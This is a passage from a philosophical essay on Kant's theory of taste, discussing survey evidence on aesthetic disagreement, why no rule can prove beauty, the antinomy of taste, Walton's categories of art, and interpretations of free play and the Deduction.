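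Cova and colleagues conclude that their original wording inflated the share of people who rejected correctness by only about ten percentage points. The answers about the tower suggest that their method has other faults, since nearly everyone should have said that one party was correct about its shape. Still, if such a question can get at most about 70% of people to say that one party is correct, 23% is only a third of that.

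Changing how the question is asked makes a larger difference. Andow (2021), in *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment*, told 142 people in Britain and the United States about two people from cultures with very different values who disagree about whether an object is beautiful. When he offered them Cova and Pain's four answers, only one participant said that one party was right, so 99% seemed to reject the idea that either was. He also had the same participants rate a series of statements on a scale. The early statements let them express other views they might have had in mind, for instance that the object may appear differently to different people. The last was that in reality the object either is beautiful or is not, whatever the two people think. Of the participants, 69% disagreed with it, 17% agreed and the rest were undecided. The result was almost the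 same when the two people came from one culture.

Andow then asked another 136 people whether various mistakes were possible, such as a painting's seeming more beautiful than it really is. On average they said yes to 4.6 of his six questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that judgments of beauty can't be correct or incorrect. Andow suggests that people may think of these judgments as correct or incorrect relative to very specific circumstances. This gives Kant some support, because it suggests that people recognise mistakes about beauty. But the same participants said yes to an average of 4.8 out of six similar questions about whether a roller-coaster is fun. If people allow for mistakes about fun just as readily, they aren't drawing Kant's line between the beautiful and the agreeable.

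### What a Kantian can say about the surveys

A Kantian might reply that the questions didn't separate the beautiful from the agreeable. Cova and colleagues asked people for something they found very beautiful, and a participant could have described a beach where he had once been happy. Kant himself complains that people call things beautiful when they merely find them charming. If many participants had the agreeable in mind, they were right to say that nobody was mistaken.

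This criticism of the instructions is fair, but it is a poor defence of Kant. Cova and Pain included agreeable things such as ketchup and silk for comparison, and participants treated the *Mona Lisa* and a nightingale in much the same way. A Kantian can insist that participants were confused about the *Mona Lisa*, but Kant introduces the distinction between the agreeable and the beautiful in §7 by appealing to how people ordinarily talk about wine and about beauty. If most people mix up the two, he can no longer appeal to how they talk.

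A better reply is that the surveys asked about the wrong thing. Kant claims that Ruth thinks Daniel *ought* to share her pleasure, but the participants had to say who was *correct*. Someone who thinks a friend ought to find a song beautiful may still hesitate to call him incorrect, because the word suggests that she could prove him wrong. In the Paris study, the last answer also said that everyone is entitled to his own opinion, which a tolerant person might choose whatever she thought of Ulrich's taste.

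The rival readings of the "ought" would also lead to different survey questions. A researcher should ask whether Daniel would come to find the song beautiful if nothing distracted or prejudiced him, if Guyer is right, or whether the song deserves to be heard, if Moran is. A person could say yes to either question and still think it makes no sense to talk about correctness.

This reply probably accounts for some of the answers, but not most of them. The 2019 version left out the remark that everyone is entitled to an opinion, and 52% still said that correctness made no sense. Kant also thinks that each party to a quarrel about beauty takes the other to have judged wrongly. If nearly everyone made the demand he describes, more than 7% should have said that one party was correct, even if some people were reluctant to use the word.

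Another defence is that people make the demand through their behaviour, whatever they say about it. Filippo Contesi and colleagues argued in 2024 that philosophers of art had always expected people to say that beauty is subjective but behave as if it were not, so the surveys only confirmed this expectation. Pietroiusti, in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism*, doubts that the philosophers they quote held this view. A philosopher can say that people act as if some judgments were right and also think that people consciously believe it. Pietroiusti also quotes Nick Zangwill, a leading defender of realism, as saying that in many cases we think that a judgment of beauty and its opposite can't both be correct. That sounds like a claim about what people think, and the surveys count against it.

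Kant is less vulnerable here than Zangwill. In §56 he quotes the saying that everyone has his own taste and calls it a commonplace with which people without taste try to escape blame, so he would not have been surprised to find it in questionnaire answers. But then the evidence that people demand agreement has to come from their behaviour, and they have other reasons for arguing about beauty. Cova and Pain compare such arguments with explaining a pun. If some friends don't laugh because they missed the double meaning, the others explain it, hoping those friends will enjoy it too. Nobody needs to think that there is a correct response to the pun. Ruth might play the song again for the same reason.

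We could tell the two apart by asking what Ruth thinks when Daniel has missed nothing and still isn't moved. The closest thing in these studies is a story that Andow gave to 151 people. In it, a man called John, who has good eyesight, looks at a car in perfect conditions and judges it beautiful or ugly. More than three quarters said that he could still be wrong. But when Andow used "pleasing" or "displeasing" instead for some of the participants, they were about as willing to say that John could be wrong.

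Finally, a Kantian can say that the number of people who make the demand doesn't matter. Some people do claim everyone's agreement, nearly a quarter of the last American group if their answers are any guide, and it is still worth asking what could entitle them to it. Cova and Pain therefore go too far when they suggest that if ordinary people don't make this claim, Kant and his successors have been trying to solve a false problem. But the surveys do count against Kant's assertion in §8 that without this claim nobody would ever have thought of using the word "beautiful". Most respondents would probably also have seen nothing funny in his joke about the man who calls a thing "beautiful for me".

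## Judging without a concept: why no rule can prove beauty

A person who calls something beautiful claims everyone's agreement, but Kant thinks she can never prove that she is right. In §8 he says that no rule can force anyone to recognise a thing as beautiful. In §17 he calls the search for a universal criterion of beauty fruitless, because such a criterion is "impossible and self-contradictory".

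When Kant says that we judge beauty without a concept, he excludes inferring that a thing is beautiful from a description of it and a rule about things of that description. We can still know what the thing is. In §16 Kant mentions a botanist who knows that a flower is the reproductive organ of a plant but pays no attention to that fact when he judges the flower by taste. It may also be possible to find a concept for the thing. *Aesthetic Normativity and the Acquisition of Empirical Concepts* argues that people who take aesthetic pleasure in a form feel that concepts can be found for it, although their judgment doesn't supply any.

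### A sonnet and a syllogism

In §34 Kant explains what a principle of taste would have to be. It would be a general premise that lets a person take the concept of an object and infer, by a syllogism, that the object is beautiful. For a sonnet, the argument might go like this:

1. Every fourteen-line poem that keeps its metre, rhymes throughout and changes direction at the ninth line is beautiful.
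2. This is a fourteen-line poem that keeps its metre, rhymes throughout and changes direction at the ninth line.
3. Therefore, this poem is beautiful.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The second premise is easy to check by counting the lines, tapping out the beat and reading the poem, so Kant has to reject the first. He says that such a principle is "absolutely impossible", because "I must feel the pleasure immediately" in perceiving the thing. But a person could reach the syllogism's conclusion without enjoying the poem, or even reading it, if a friend had told her about its form.

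The first premise is too crude, since there are plenty of dull sonnets. A defender of rules might add that the images must be fresh and the rhymes unforced. But "fresh" and "unforced" are already partly verdicts, so a reader needs taste to tell whether a poem meets these conditions. If the defender uses only conditions that anyone can check without taste, someone can probably write a dull poem that meets them all. In the Preface, Kant mentions a related difficulty about the power of judgment in general. If it had to follow an objective rule, he says, people would need a further power of judgment to decide whether the rule applied to a given case.

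Kant's text contains two reasons for rejecting the first premise, and they prove different things. One is that a judgment of taste rests on the speaker's own pleasure, whereas a conclusion rests on its premises. So even if the syllogism's conclusion were true, the person who drew it would not have made a judgment of taste. This follows from Kant's definition, but it doesn't show that the first premise is false. He allows "All tulips are beautiful" (§33) as a generalisation, just as he did with roses.

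The other reason concerns how anyone could know the first premise. In §37 Kant says that a person can discover only by inner perception that pleasure accompanies her perception of a particular thing. A rule about sonnets could therefore only sum up sonnets that people have already enjoyed, and a reader might not enjoy the next one that fits it. Such a reader would say that the rule has an exception, as the gardener would if her catalogue rose turned out dull. She would revise the rule rather than distrust her feeling, because the rule has no authority beyond the feelings it sums up.

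These reasons show that no rule can prove a thing beautiful, but they leave open whether a rule could match the verdicts of good judges. A verdict can't rest both on feeling alone and on a concept, but a description could, without contradiction, happen to fit all the beautiful sonnets and no others. Kant does give a reason to doubt that anyone could write such a description. He says in §§46–47 that beautiful art comes from genius, a natural talent for producing things for which nobody can give a definite rule. Other people then get the rule from the finished work, which they use as a model. A description based on all the sonnets written so far might therefore not fit the next original one. This makes a complete rule unlikely, but doesn't show that one is impossible.

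In Kant's day, regularity was a popular candidate for a rule. In the General Remark after §22, Kant notes that critics commonly offered the circle, the square and the cube as the simplest and least disputable examples of beauty. He saw that either they or he must be wrong, because people call a figure regular only by thinking of it under a concept that prescribes its shape. He answers that nobody needs taste to prefer a circle to a scrawl. People prefer regular figures because they are easy to measure and divide, and they dislike a room with slanting walls because it defeats the purpose of a room. This is plausible for rooms but less so for a circle drawn on paper, which someone may like to look at with no thought of measuring it. Kant can still accept that a circle may be beautiful, as long as he denies that its regularity proves it.

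### The man who stops his ears

In §33 Kant imagines a man reading him a poem, or taking him to a play, that he doesn't like. The man defends the work by citing the rules of Charles Batteux, a French theorist who tried to derive all the fine arts from a single principle, and of the German dramatist and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing. He points out that the passages Kant dislikes follow these rules perfectly. Kant replies, "I stop my ears". He would sooner suppose that the rules are false, or that they don't apply to this case, than let a proof decide his verdict.

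Kant thinks that a listener can follow every step of an argument that a tragedy is beautiful, find no mistake, and still be entitled to say that it isn't. Lessing is a good opponent because he said that the principles of Aristotle's *Poetics* were as certain as Euclid's, as Bernard mentions in his introduction. If Lessing was right, a listener who followed the argument would have to accept the verdict.

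The listener's refusal can look stubborn, but he refuses only to call the play beautiful when it has given him no pleasure. He may have been tired or missed the point of the last act, and then he ought to see the play again. Kant leaves room for this, since he says in §34 that critics can and should help to correct and extend people's judgments of taste. But if the listener gave in to the argument, he would be repeating Lessing's verdict, and he would be doing much the same if he gave in to "a hundred voices" praising the play.

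Kant's other example is a dish. Someone lists all the ingredients, remarks that Kant likes each of them, and rightly praises the food as wholesome. None of this sways Kant, who judges the dish by tasting it himself. Dubos had said the same about the ragout. Kant suggests that this need to taste for oneself is one of the main reasons why people call the ability to judge beauty "taste". He also borrows Hume's remark that critics can reason more plausibly than cooks, but adds that critics can no more prove their judgments than cooks can.

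The list of ingredients also suggests why a rule that adds up merits would fail. A guest may like chocolate, anchovies and raspberries and still have good reason to doubt a pudding that contains all three. Similarly, a poem may have a striking image in every line and be exhausting to read. Praising the food as wholesome fails for a different reason, because it concerns whether the dish is good for him, not whether he likes its taste. The comparison with food applies only to how a person reaches the verdict, not to who is expected to agree with it.

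### The antinomy of taste

People can't prove their verdicts about beauty, yet they argue about them as if someone were right. In §§55–57, Kant presents this as an antinomy, a conflict between two principles that both seem unavoidable.

Kant starts from two common sayings. The first, "every one has his own taste", means that a judgment of beauty has no right to anyone else's agreement. The second, "there is no disputing about taste", means that the judgment may rest on something that holds for other people too, but that proofs can't settle it. Kant thinks a third proposition belongs between them, that people can quarrel about taste even though they can't dispute about it. He says everybody knows this, although it never became a proverb.

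He uses these two words in a special way. People who *dispute* try to reach agreement by means of definite concepts and proofs, as two neighbours might over the area of a garden. People who *quarrel* also want to reach agreement, but they have no such proofs. Ruth and Daniel could quarrel about the song for a whole evening. According to Kant, this makes sense only if they can hope to agree in the end, and they can hope for that only if their verdicts rest on something that isn't merely private. The first saying denies exactly this. The result is a thesis and an antithesis:

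- **Thesis.** The judgment of taste does not rest on concepts, because if it did, people could dispute about it and settle the matter by proofs.
- **Antithesis.** The judgment of taste does rest on concepts, because if it did not, people could not even quarrel about it or claim that others must agree.

In §57, Kant resolves the conflict between the thesis and the antithesis by arguing that "concept" means something different in each. The thesis is that judgments of taste don't rest on determinate concepts, such as *square* or *sonnet*, whose features people can state and whose examples they can point to in experience. The antithesis is that these judgments rest on an indeterminate concept. Nothing that anyone perceives can correspond to this concept, and nobody can use it to learn or prove anything about an object. Because the two claims are about different kinds of concept, both can be true.

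The indeterminate concept is the concept of the supersensible. Kant holds that people know things only as they appear to the senses, and that something they can think of but never know underlies these appearances. In §57 he proposes that a judgment of taste refers to this unknown something, which underlies both the object and the person judging it. He adds that the ground of the judgment lies "perhaps" in the concept of the "supersensible substrate of humanity", meaning whatever underlies human beings as they appear.

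Kant thinks there are only two ways to avoid the antinomy, corresponding to the two accounts of taste he inherited. One is to say that a judgment of taste is correct merely because many people happen to agree, since they are built alike. The other is to side with Baumgarten, whom Kant argues against in §15. An ordinary man and a philosopher who both call fraud unjust have the same grounds, but the philosopher sees them clearly. If judgments of beauty were like this, someone who thought clearly enough could state the grounds and prove the verdict, and the thesis would be false.

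### Does the solution explain anything?

Kant's solution removes the contradiction, and he claims no more for it than that, since he thinks it "sufficient" to show that both propositions can be true. He adds that the idea of the supersensible is the only key to a faculty "whose sources are hidden from us", and that nobody can make it any more intelligible.

But the appeal to the supersensible probably won't satisfy a reader who wants to know why Ruth may expect Daniel to agree with her. On Kant's view the supersensible underlies everything that people perceive, the ragged rose as much as the beautiful one, so it can't be what makes only one of them beautiful. Nobody can know anything through it either, so it is hard to see how it could give Ruth and Daniel the hope of agreeing that Kant said they need. Perhaps he means only that, deep down, humanity is the same in everyone. In that case the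 claim needs an argument, and calling the common element supersensible makes it impossible to give one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in §57 Kant departs from the standard use of "concept", which refers to a kind of representation that can play a part in knowledge. But the antithesis seems to need the standard use. According to it, without concepts nobody could claim that others must agree. That sounds right if a concept is something other people can also apply, as they can apply *square*. It is much less obvious if nobody can apply the concept to anything.

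Kant may not have needed a concept in the antithesis. Quarrelling requires verdicts to rest on something people share, and he had already proposed in §9 that they share a state of mind. If that proposal works, he could have written that judgments of taste rest on a common ground and avoided the contradiction. If it doesn't, an unknowable concept is a poor substitute. He seems to have wanted the supersensible partly for the sake of his system. The first two Critiques also contain antinomies that he resolves by looking beyond the world of the senses, and in a remark after §57 he points out that there are three kinds of antinomy, one for each of the higher powers of the mind. Readers who accept the rest of that system may be impressed. For others, the useful part of these sections is the distinction between quarrelling and disputing, which describes arguments about beauty well and doesn't depend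 on his solution to the antinomy.

### Knowing what a thing is

Another objection is that Kant's judge knows too little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the British philosopher Richard Wollheim argued in 1980 that a view like Kant's would require people to appreciate things with an "empty cognitive stock", making no use of their ability to tell one kind of thing from another. Yet someone who can't recognise a fugue's main tune when it returns in a lower voice seems to miss most of its beauty. The entry names a 1997 article by Christopher Janaway as a reply.

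Kant can answer part of this from what he says about the syllogism. He objects to inferring the verdict from a concept, and a listener who uses her knowledge of fugues to hear the tune come back isn't inferring anything about beauty. Her knowledge affects what she hears, which then pleases her or doesn't. If it doesn't, it would be no use telling her that the piece is a fugue and that the tune returns four times. Such knowledge may help cause a verdict without being its ground.

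In other cases, though, the knowledge seems to be part of the judgment itself, and Kant allows for these in §16 by distinguishing two kinds of beauty. Free beauty presupposes no concept of what the thing ought to be, while dependent beauty presupposes such a concept and also takes into account how well the thing matches it. Kant counts flowers, hummingbirds, birds of paradise and many seashells as free beauties. He also includes some human products, such as the foliage on wallpaper and all music without words, because they represent nothing. A church, a horse and a human being have dependent beauty, because people judge them by what they are meant to be.

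Kant says that a designer could add many things that please the eye immediately to a building if it were not meant to be a church. Spirals might look splendid on a ballroom ceiling but be wrong above an altar. A deep curve may be graceful in a vase, but a rider who sees the same curve in a horse's back sees an animal that can't carry him well. A flower doesn't have to suit a purpose to be beautiful. A botanist knows what its parts are for, but he finds a petal no less beautiful if it attracts no bees.

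Kant accepts that people can lay down rules for the beauty of things with a definite purpose, and he thinks taste gains by this because it becomes more settled. He insists, though, that these "are not rules of taste" but rules for combining taste with reason, or the beautiful with the good. An architect can use a rule against ballroom ceilings in churches to exclude some attractive designs, but not to work out which designs are attractive, and he could obey every such rule and still build an ugly church. Kant adds that, strictly speaking, beauty and goodness don't improve each other, so a church isn't a better place of worship for being beautiful, or more beautiful for being a good place of worship.

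Kant also hopes the distinction will settle many arguments. Suppose one visitor admires the swirling gold on a church ceiling simply as a pattern, and another thinks it appalling in a place of prayer and accuses him of bad taste. According to Kant, both are right, because the first judges what is before his eyes and the second what he has in his thoughts. This probably settles some arguments, but it doesn't help when two people both judge the ceiling as a church ceiling, agree about what a church is for, and still disagree about its beauty.

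### Guernica among the guernicas

The church example suggests that a person first enjoys how a thing looks and then checks whether its look suits its purpose. Walton's *Categories of Art* (1970) gives a reason to think that knowing what kind of thing it is can matter before that check.

Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes works of art called guernicas. They all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces are raised like relief maps, some with gentle hills and some with jagged peaks. If Picasso's picture turned up there, people would see it as a perfectly flat guernica. In the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton says that the picture seems violent and dynamic to us, but would probably strike them as "cold, stark, lifeless, or serene and restful", or perhaps just as boring. They would ignore its shapes,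 which every guernica has, and notice its flatness, which we ignore because we expect paintings to be flat.

According to Walton, people see a work as belonging to a category, which affects how its features count. Some features are standard for the category, as flatness is for paintings. Others vary, and still others count against membership, like a lump of metal sticking out of a canvas. The same shapes are variable for a painting and standard for a guernica. So how a work seems depends on the category the viewer sees it in, even when the surface is the same.

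Walton's example is harder for Kant than the church. The visitor who admires the gold swirls and the one who condemns them could at least agree that the swirls are graceful, but Walton's two societies can't agree about what the picture is like to look at. They disagree about whether it is violent or restful. That is not yet a disagreement about its beauty, though a person who finds the picture boring is unlikely to find it beautiful. If Walton is right, the picture may have no look that a viewer could judge after setting aside every such category.

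Even so, Walton's argument doesn't make beauty provable by syllogism. No rule leads from "this is a painting with these shapes" to "this is violent", let alone to "this is beautiful", so a viewer has to look. She need not consciously apply the category as a concept. Ransom, in *Waltonian Perceptualism*, argues that many readers have misunderstood Walton, because on his view a person can perceive a work in its correct category without knowing any art history. Someone who has grown up among paintings overlooks their flatness without first reflecting that paintings are flat. In the subtitle of *Aesthetic Properties*, a later restatement of his view, Walton calls aesthetic properties both "context dependent" and "perceptual".

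Walton's view is most damaging to Kant's claim that everyone ought to agree. Kant says that the two visitors to the church are each right in their own way, but Walton thinks that some categories are correct for a work and others are not, and that the history of how it was made helps decide which. If so, a member of the other society who finds *Guernica* restful is mistaken, however carefully and disinterestedly he has looked. Someone who says that everyone ought to find it beautiful would then have to mean everyone who has learned to see it as a painting. A Kantian can accept this, since everyone could in principle learn. But the verdict would then depend on a particular education, and the argument in §6 does not show that everyone would share a pleasure that results from such an education.

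### An obituary, a sonnet and a nonsense verse

Writing offers good examples of rules that people can apply without taste, because so much of it has a purpose or a fixed form.

An obituary in a local newspaper has to tell readers who has died, what she did and when the funeral is. An editor can check the name, the dates, whether the age fits the dates, and whether a surviving son has been left out. She can also enforce some rules of tone, such as no jokes at the widower's expense. If the writer compares the dead woman's life to the tides for half a page, the comparison may be lovely, but the editor will still cut it because it doesn't suit the obituary's purpose, just as Kant's architect leaves ornaments off a church. In §48, Kant says that people want a sermon or a moral treatise to have a pleasing form but don't call it a work of beautiful art, because the form is only a vehicle for something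 else. His remark that beauty and perfection add nothing to each other also seems right here, since correcting the date of death makes the obituary better without making its last sentence more beautiful.

The rules of a sonnet concern its form. A reader could check the number of lines, the metre and the rhymes against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Kant wants to keep such rules. In §43 he says that poetry needs correct and rich language, prosody and metre, and that without some mechanism of this kind the spirit of a work would have no body and would evaporate. In §47 he makes fun of writers who throw off all rules in order to look like geniuses, as if they would look better on a wild horse than on a trained one.

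But these rules say what a sonnet is, and a poem that breaks them is, at worst, not a sonnet. Gerard Manley Hopkins's "Pied Beauty" has ten lines and a fragment of an eleventh, and he called it a curtal, or shortened, sonnet. Someone who denies that it is a sonnet has not said whether it is beautiful. Keeping the rules does not make a poem beautiful either. In §49 Kant says that a poem may be neat and elegant, and taste may find nothing to blame in it, while it is still "without spirit". So a reader could agree that a sonnet deserves full marks for form and still never want to read it again.

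Even nonsense verse, which seems the freest of the three and the closest thing in writing to Kant's wallpaper foliage, has plenty that can be checked. In "Jabberwocky" (1871), Lewis Carroll keeps to a strict metre and rhyme, and puts each invented word where English grammar allows a word of that sort. Readers also need to know that the poem is nonsense verse, because someone who took it for an ordinary ballad would think it full of misprints. And since it tells of a boy who kills a monster, it represents something, so it can't be as free as the foliage.

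No rule covers the choice of the invented words in "Jabberwocky". If we replace "slithy" in the first line with "grobby", the metre, the grammar and the degree of nonsense stay the same, but most readers will probably feel that the line is worse. Someone could answer that "slithy" works because it suggests "slimy" and "lithe", as Humpty Dumpty says in *Through the Looking-Glass*. It does suggest them, but plenty of words that suggest two others would be no good there. Kant warns in §46 that originality isn't enough for genius, because there can also be "original nonsense", so the products of genius must also be models for other people. He wasn't thinking of nonsense verse, but the point applies to it, since anyone can invent words.

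### Is any judgment of art pure?

These examples raise the question of whether a judgment of taste about a poem or a painting is ever pure. In §16 Kant says that a judgment is not pure if it depends on a concept of what the thing is meant to be. In §48 he says that art always involves a purpose, so whoever calls something beautiful as a work of art must first have such a concept and must also take the work's perfection into account. Judgments about art would then seem never to be pure, and most of what Kant says about beauty would apply directly only to things like flowers and shells.

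The two sections don't fit together easily, because wallpaper is also a human product and Kant calls its foliage a free beauty. He may think that people can look at wallpaper without treating it as art. In §16 he says that a person can make a pure judgment about a thing with a purpose if he doesn't know the purpose or ignores it. A listener who knows no Italian, for example, might enjoy an Italian sonnet simply as sound, but nobody would say she had appreciated the sonnet.

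The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two solutions. Henry Allison argues that a judgment of dependent beauty contains a pure judgment of taste as one component. The whole judgment takes account of what the thing is, but the component remains pure. Tuna (2018) argues that works of genius are free beauties, so judgments about them can be pure without being divided in this way.

Tuna's view fits Kant's account of genius, since no concept or rule settles in advance how a work of genius should turn out. But §48 seems to be about beautiful art in general, which according to Kant is always the work of genius, and there he says plainly that the judge has to consider its perfection. Allison's view is easier to square with the text. It also describes the obituary well, because a reader can admire the sentence about the tides and agree with the editor's decision to cut it. It works less well for cases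 like *Guernica*, where the viewer's sense of what kind of thing she is looking at has already shaped what pleases her, which makes the pure component harder to separate. Allison could answer that the component is pure so long as the viewer doesn't infer it from the category, however much the category has influenced what she sees.

In §16, Kant calls a judgment "pure" when nothing else is mixed into it, and the word doesn't describe how much the thing judged is worth. He even says that the mind as a whole gains when a thing both pleases by its look and suits its purpose. The section therefore supports Eva Schaper and Paul Guyer, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both reject some critics' conclusion that Kant must rank wallpaper above the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel.

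On Allison's reading, a reader's preference for "slithy" over "grobby" is a good example of one she can't derive from the kind of poem or its rules, even after considering both. If she claims that everyone ought to share it, she has only her pleasure in the line to support the claim.

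## Free play: Kant's argument that the feeling can be shared

Someone who says that everyone ought to prefer "slithy" is justified only if her pleasure in the line comes from something that other people have too. Kant thinks people can share the free play of imagination and understanding because they use these same two powers whenever they recognise anything.

### From a kettle to a pattern

Suppose Ruth walks into a strange kitchen and sees a kettle. On the account Kant gave in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, she doesn't receive the kettle ready-made through her eyes. Her senses supply a scatter of impressions, such as a curve, a gleam, a dark handle and a patch of shadow on the wall, and she has to organise them. Slowed down, the process goes roughly like this:

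1. She takes in the impressions one after another.
2. She keeps hold of the earlier ones while she goes on to the later ones, so that she still has the handle in mind when she gets to the spout.
3. She recognises that some of them belong together as parts of one thing, a kettle.

In §9 Kant says that imagination does the gathering and understanding provides the unity. Imagination here is the ability to collect what the senses supply and hold it together, which has little to do with making things up. It can fail, as Kant shows in §26 by citing a French traveller, Savary, who warned against standing too close to the pyramids. Kant explains that a person up close has partly forgotten the lowest tiers before his eye reaches the top. Understanding is the ability to use concepts. When Ruth recognises the kettle, the concept gives her a rule for the gathering, by which the spout belongs to the kettle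 and the shadow doesn't.

A panel of glazed tiles hangs above the stove. Dark and light shapes interlock across it, and a band that seems to end in one corner reappears in another. Ruth gathers these shapes and holds them together just as she did with the kettle, and they keep fitting. But she isn't trying to find out what anything is, and no concept determines which shapes she connects or when she stops. Kant says in §9 that the two powers are now in free play, because "no definite concept limits them to a particular rule of cognition". To schematise a concept is to turn it into a way of organising what one sees, as Ruth did with the concept *kettle*. In judging beauty, Kant says in §35 (in Meredith's translation), imagination "schematizes without a concept".

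This sounds paradoxical, and in the General Remark after §22 Kant concedes that it is a contradiction for imagination to be free and yet to obey laws of its own accord, since only understanding supplies laws. His answer is "a conformity to law without a law". The tiles happen to have the sort of form that Ruth might have imagined if she had been free to invent one, and that form also suits understanding. So the shapes fit together as if they followed a rule, although she hasn't applied one.

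Kant's examples show that either imagination or understanding can spoil the free play between them. William Marsden, who wrote a description of Sumatra, found that the wild beauty all around him lost its attraction, but a pepper garden in the middle of the forest, with its stakes in parallel rows, delighted him. Kant answers that if Marsden had spent a whole day in the garden, he would have found it a burden, because once understanding has found the order it needs, the rows leave imagination nothing to do. A hearth fire or a rippling brook has the opposite fault. Its changing shapes entertain imagination "in free play", but Kant says it isn't beautiful, because its charm lies mostly in the fancies we make up as we watch. So the free play by which he explains beauty must involve understanding too.

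Since Ruth applies no concept, she can become aware of this harmony only by feeling it, as "the more lively play of both mental powers" (§9). In §10 Kant describes pleasure in general as awareness that something tends to keep a person in the state she is in. This fits Ruth's case, since she keeps looking at the tiles though nothing requires her to.

### One pattern, three interpretations

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's explanations of free play are largely metaphorical, so his readers have had to work out what free play could be. In 2006 Paul Guyer sorted their answers into three groups.

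On a precognitive interpretation, Ruth carries out the first two steps without the third. She takes in the shapes on the tiles and holds them together, but she doesn't bring them under a concept. Guyer defended a view like this in 1979. The view fits the moment when the bands cohere before she has found a word for their arrangement. But she knows that she is looking at tiles, and someone who calls a rose beautiful has usually recognised it as a rose. If free play stops short of recognition, it is hard to see how it can continue once she knows what is in front of her.

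On a multicognitive interpretation, such as Henry Allison's, she thinks of many concepts and settles on none. The dark shapes look like leaves, then the light ones like birds, then the whole panel like water. This explains why she keeps looking. But few people enjoy it when a coat on the back of a door in a dark room looks like a man, then a curtain, then a coat. The tiles might also please her without reminding her of anything, and Kant thought the foliage on wallpaper pleases us in this way.

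On a metacognitive interpretation, which Guyer himself came to prefer, Ruth can apply concepts to what she sees. She correctly sees a tiled wall with a repeating pattern, but the shapes are more unified than those concepts require. If a builder took the tiles down and put them back in random order, the result would still be a tiled wall. This interpretation seems the most promising of the three, because Ruth can know what she is looking at and still admire one tiled wall and ignore another. But it doesn't explain what the extra unity is. If it were only symmetry or repetition, anyone could check for it, and the pepper garden would have plenty. So it has to be a unity that she can feel but not define, which adds little to what Kant wrote.

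Williams (2022) proposes explaining free play in terms of attention. When Ruth wants to know whether the kettle is full, she looks at whatever would tell her, but when she looks at the tiles, her attention is free to roam. This is easier to picture than a surplus of unity, but it doesn't explain why she enjoys letting her attention roam over the tiles and not over a gravel path.

### Does the pleasure come first?

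Kant opens §9 by asking whether the pleasure comes before the judging or the judging before the pleasure, and he calls the solution "the key to the Critique of Taste". He argues that the judging must come first and be the ground of the pleasure. If Ruth called the tiles beautiful because she already enjoyed them, her pleasure would be mere pleasantness in the sensation and would count only for her. But Kant has said since §1 that a judgment of taste rests on pleasure, so his account seems circular.

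Guyer avoids the circle by distinguishing two acts of judging in Kant's account. First, Ruth's imagination and understanding engage freely with the tiles, which gives her pleasure. Then she reflects on the source of the pleasure and concludes that other people could share it. But this reading conflicts with a sentence in §9, where Kant says that the pleasure results from people's ability to share the state of mind, not merely from the state itself. Guyer dismisses the sentence as a remnant of an earlier theory that doesn't fit the rest of the account. Allison would instead amend it so that the pleasure results from a state that, as it happens, people can share.

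Hannah Ginsborg thinks there is only one act. When Ruth finds the tiles beautiful, she takes her present state of mind to be the one anyone ought to have in looking at them, and she experiences this as pleasure. The judgment refers to itself, because the state she takes to be appropriate is the state of making that judgment. On this view free play, the pleasure and the judgment are the same thing, so free play is not a separate process that causes the pleasure.

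Ginsborg's reading can keep the awkward sentence, but Allison finds the self-reference "inherently implausible". He also objects that her view leaves no room for judgments of ugliness. If Daniel thinks the tiles are hideous and believes everyone should, he too takes his state of mind to be appropriate, though it isn't pleasant. Ginsborg answers that ugliness has no characteristic feeling. Apart from things we find harmful or disgusting, we call something ugly when it lacks the beauty we expected. That may be true of a dull vase in a museum, but it seems less true of tiles that make Daniel want to leave the kitchen.

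Kant's text supports both sides. In §12 he says that awareness of the purposive play of a person's powers "is the pleasure itself", which is close to Ginsborg's view. In §37, however, he says it is an empirical judgment that I perceive and judge an object with pleasure, but an a priori judgment that I find it beautiful and so attribute the pleasure to everyone. Someone could apparently make the first judgment without the second, as Guyer's account allows. Béatrice Longuenesse combines the two views by supposing that Ruth feels two pleasures, one from the free play and another from her awareness that people can share it.

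Guyer's order of events seems truer to experience, since Ruth may enjoy the tiles for some time before she thinks that anyone else should. But on his account, her claim that others should agree rests on an inference about where her pleasure came from, and she may get that wrong. Kant also considers a simpler explanation of the link with other people, that human beings are sociable and like to share their states of mind. He grants that this would easily explain why sharing is pleasant, but it doesn't entitle Ruth to her claim.

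### The Deduction

In §36, Kant asks how a person who has only her own pleasure to go on can attribute that pleasure to everyone without waiting to find out whether they agree. He calls his answer a "Deduction", which he describes in §30 as "a derivation of its title", meaning a justification of the judgment's claim. Only judgments that claim to hold necessarily need one, so no Deduction is needed for a liking for Canary wine.

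The core of the argument is in §38:

1. In a pure judgment of taste, the pleasure comes merely from judging the form of a thing, not from sensation or from a concept.
2. So the pleasure is a feeling that the thing suits our power of judgment.
3. Leaving out sensation and concepts, the only thing left for it to suit is what a person needs in order to judge at all, namely imagination and understanding working together.
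4. Everyone has this, because nobody could know anything without it.
5. So if a thing suits these conditions, we may assume that it suits them in everyone.
6. So we may rightly expect the pleasure from everyone.

Kant remarks that the argument is easy because he doesn't have to prove that beauty is a real property of things. In a footnote, he defends the fourth premise by arguing that if people's powers of knowing worked in different ways, they couldn't communicate their ideas or even their knowledge. That seems reasonable, since Ruth and Daniel can talk to each other about ordinary things such as kettles.

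He had already tried a similar argument in §21:

1. People can communicate what they know. Otherwise the sceptic would be right, and supposed knowledge would be a mere play of ideas in each person's head.
2. So they can also communicate the state of mind that knowledge requires, in which imagination and understanding stand in a suitable proportion.
3. The proportion varies from object to object, but one proportion must be the best for both powers with regard to knowledge.
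4. Only feeling, and not a concept, can tell a person when her powers stand in that proportion.
5. So people can communicate this feeling too, which presupposes a common sense.

Kant describes this common sense as an ideal norm in §22. He does not mention the best proportion again in §38, which matters for the main objection to the Deduction.

### Either everything is beautiful or the argument fails

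When Ruth recognises a grey filing cabinet, her imagination and understanding have worked together successfully. If free play takes nothing more, the cabinet is beautiful, and so is everything else anyone has ever recognised. If it takes more, the fourth premise doesn't show that everyone can share the feeling, because that premise covers only what people need in order to know things, and they might all have that and still differ in the rest. Philosophers including Guyer, Ralf Meerbote, Allison and Miles Rind have discussed this dilemma.

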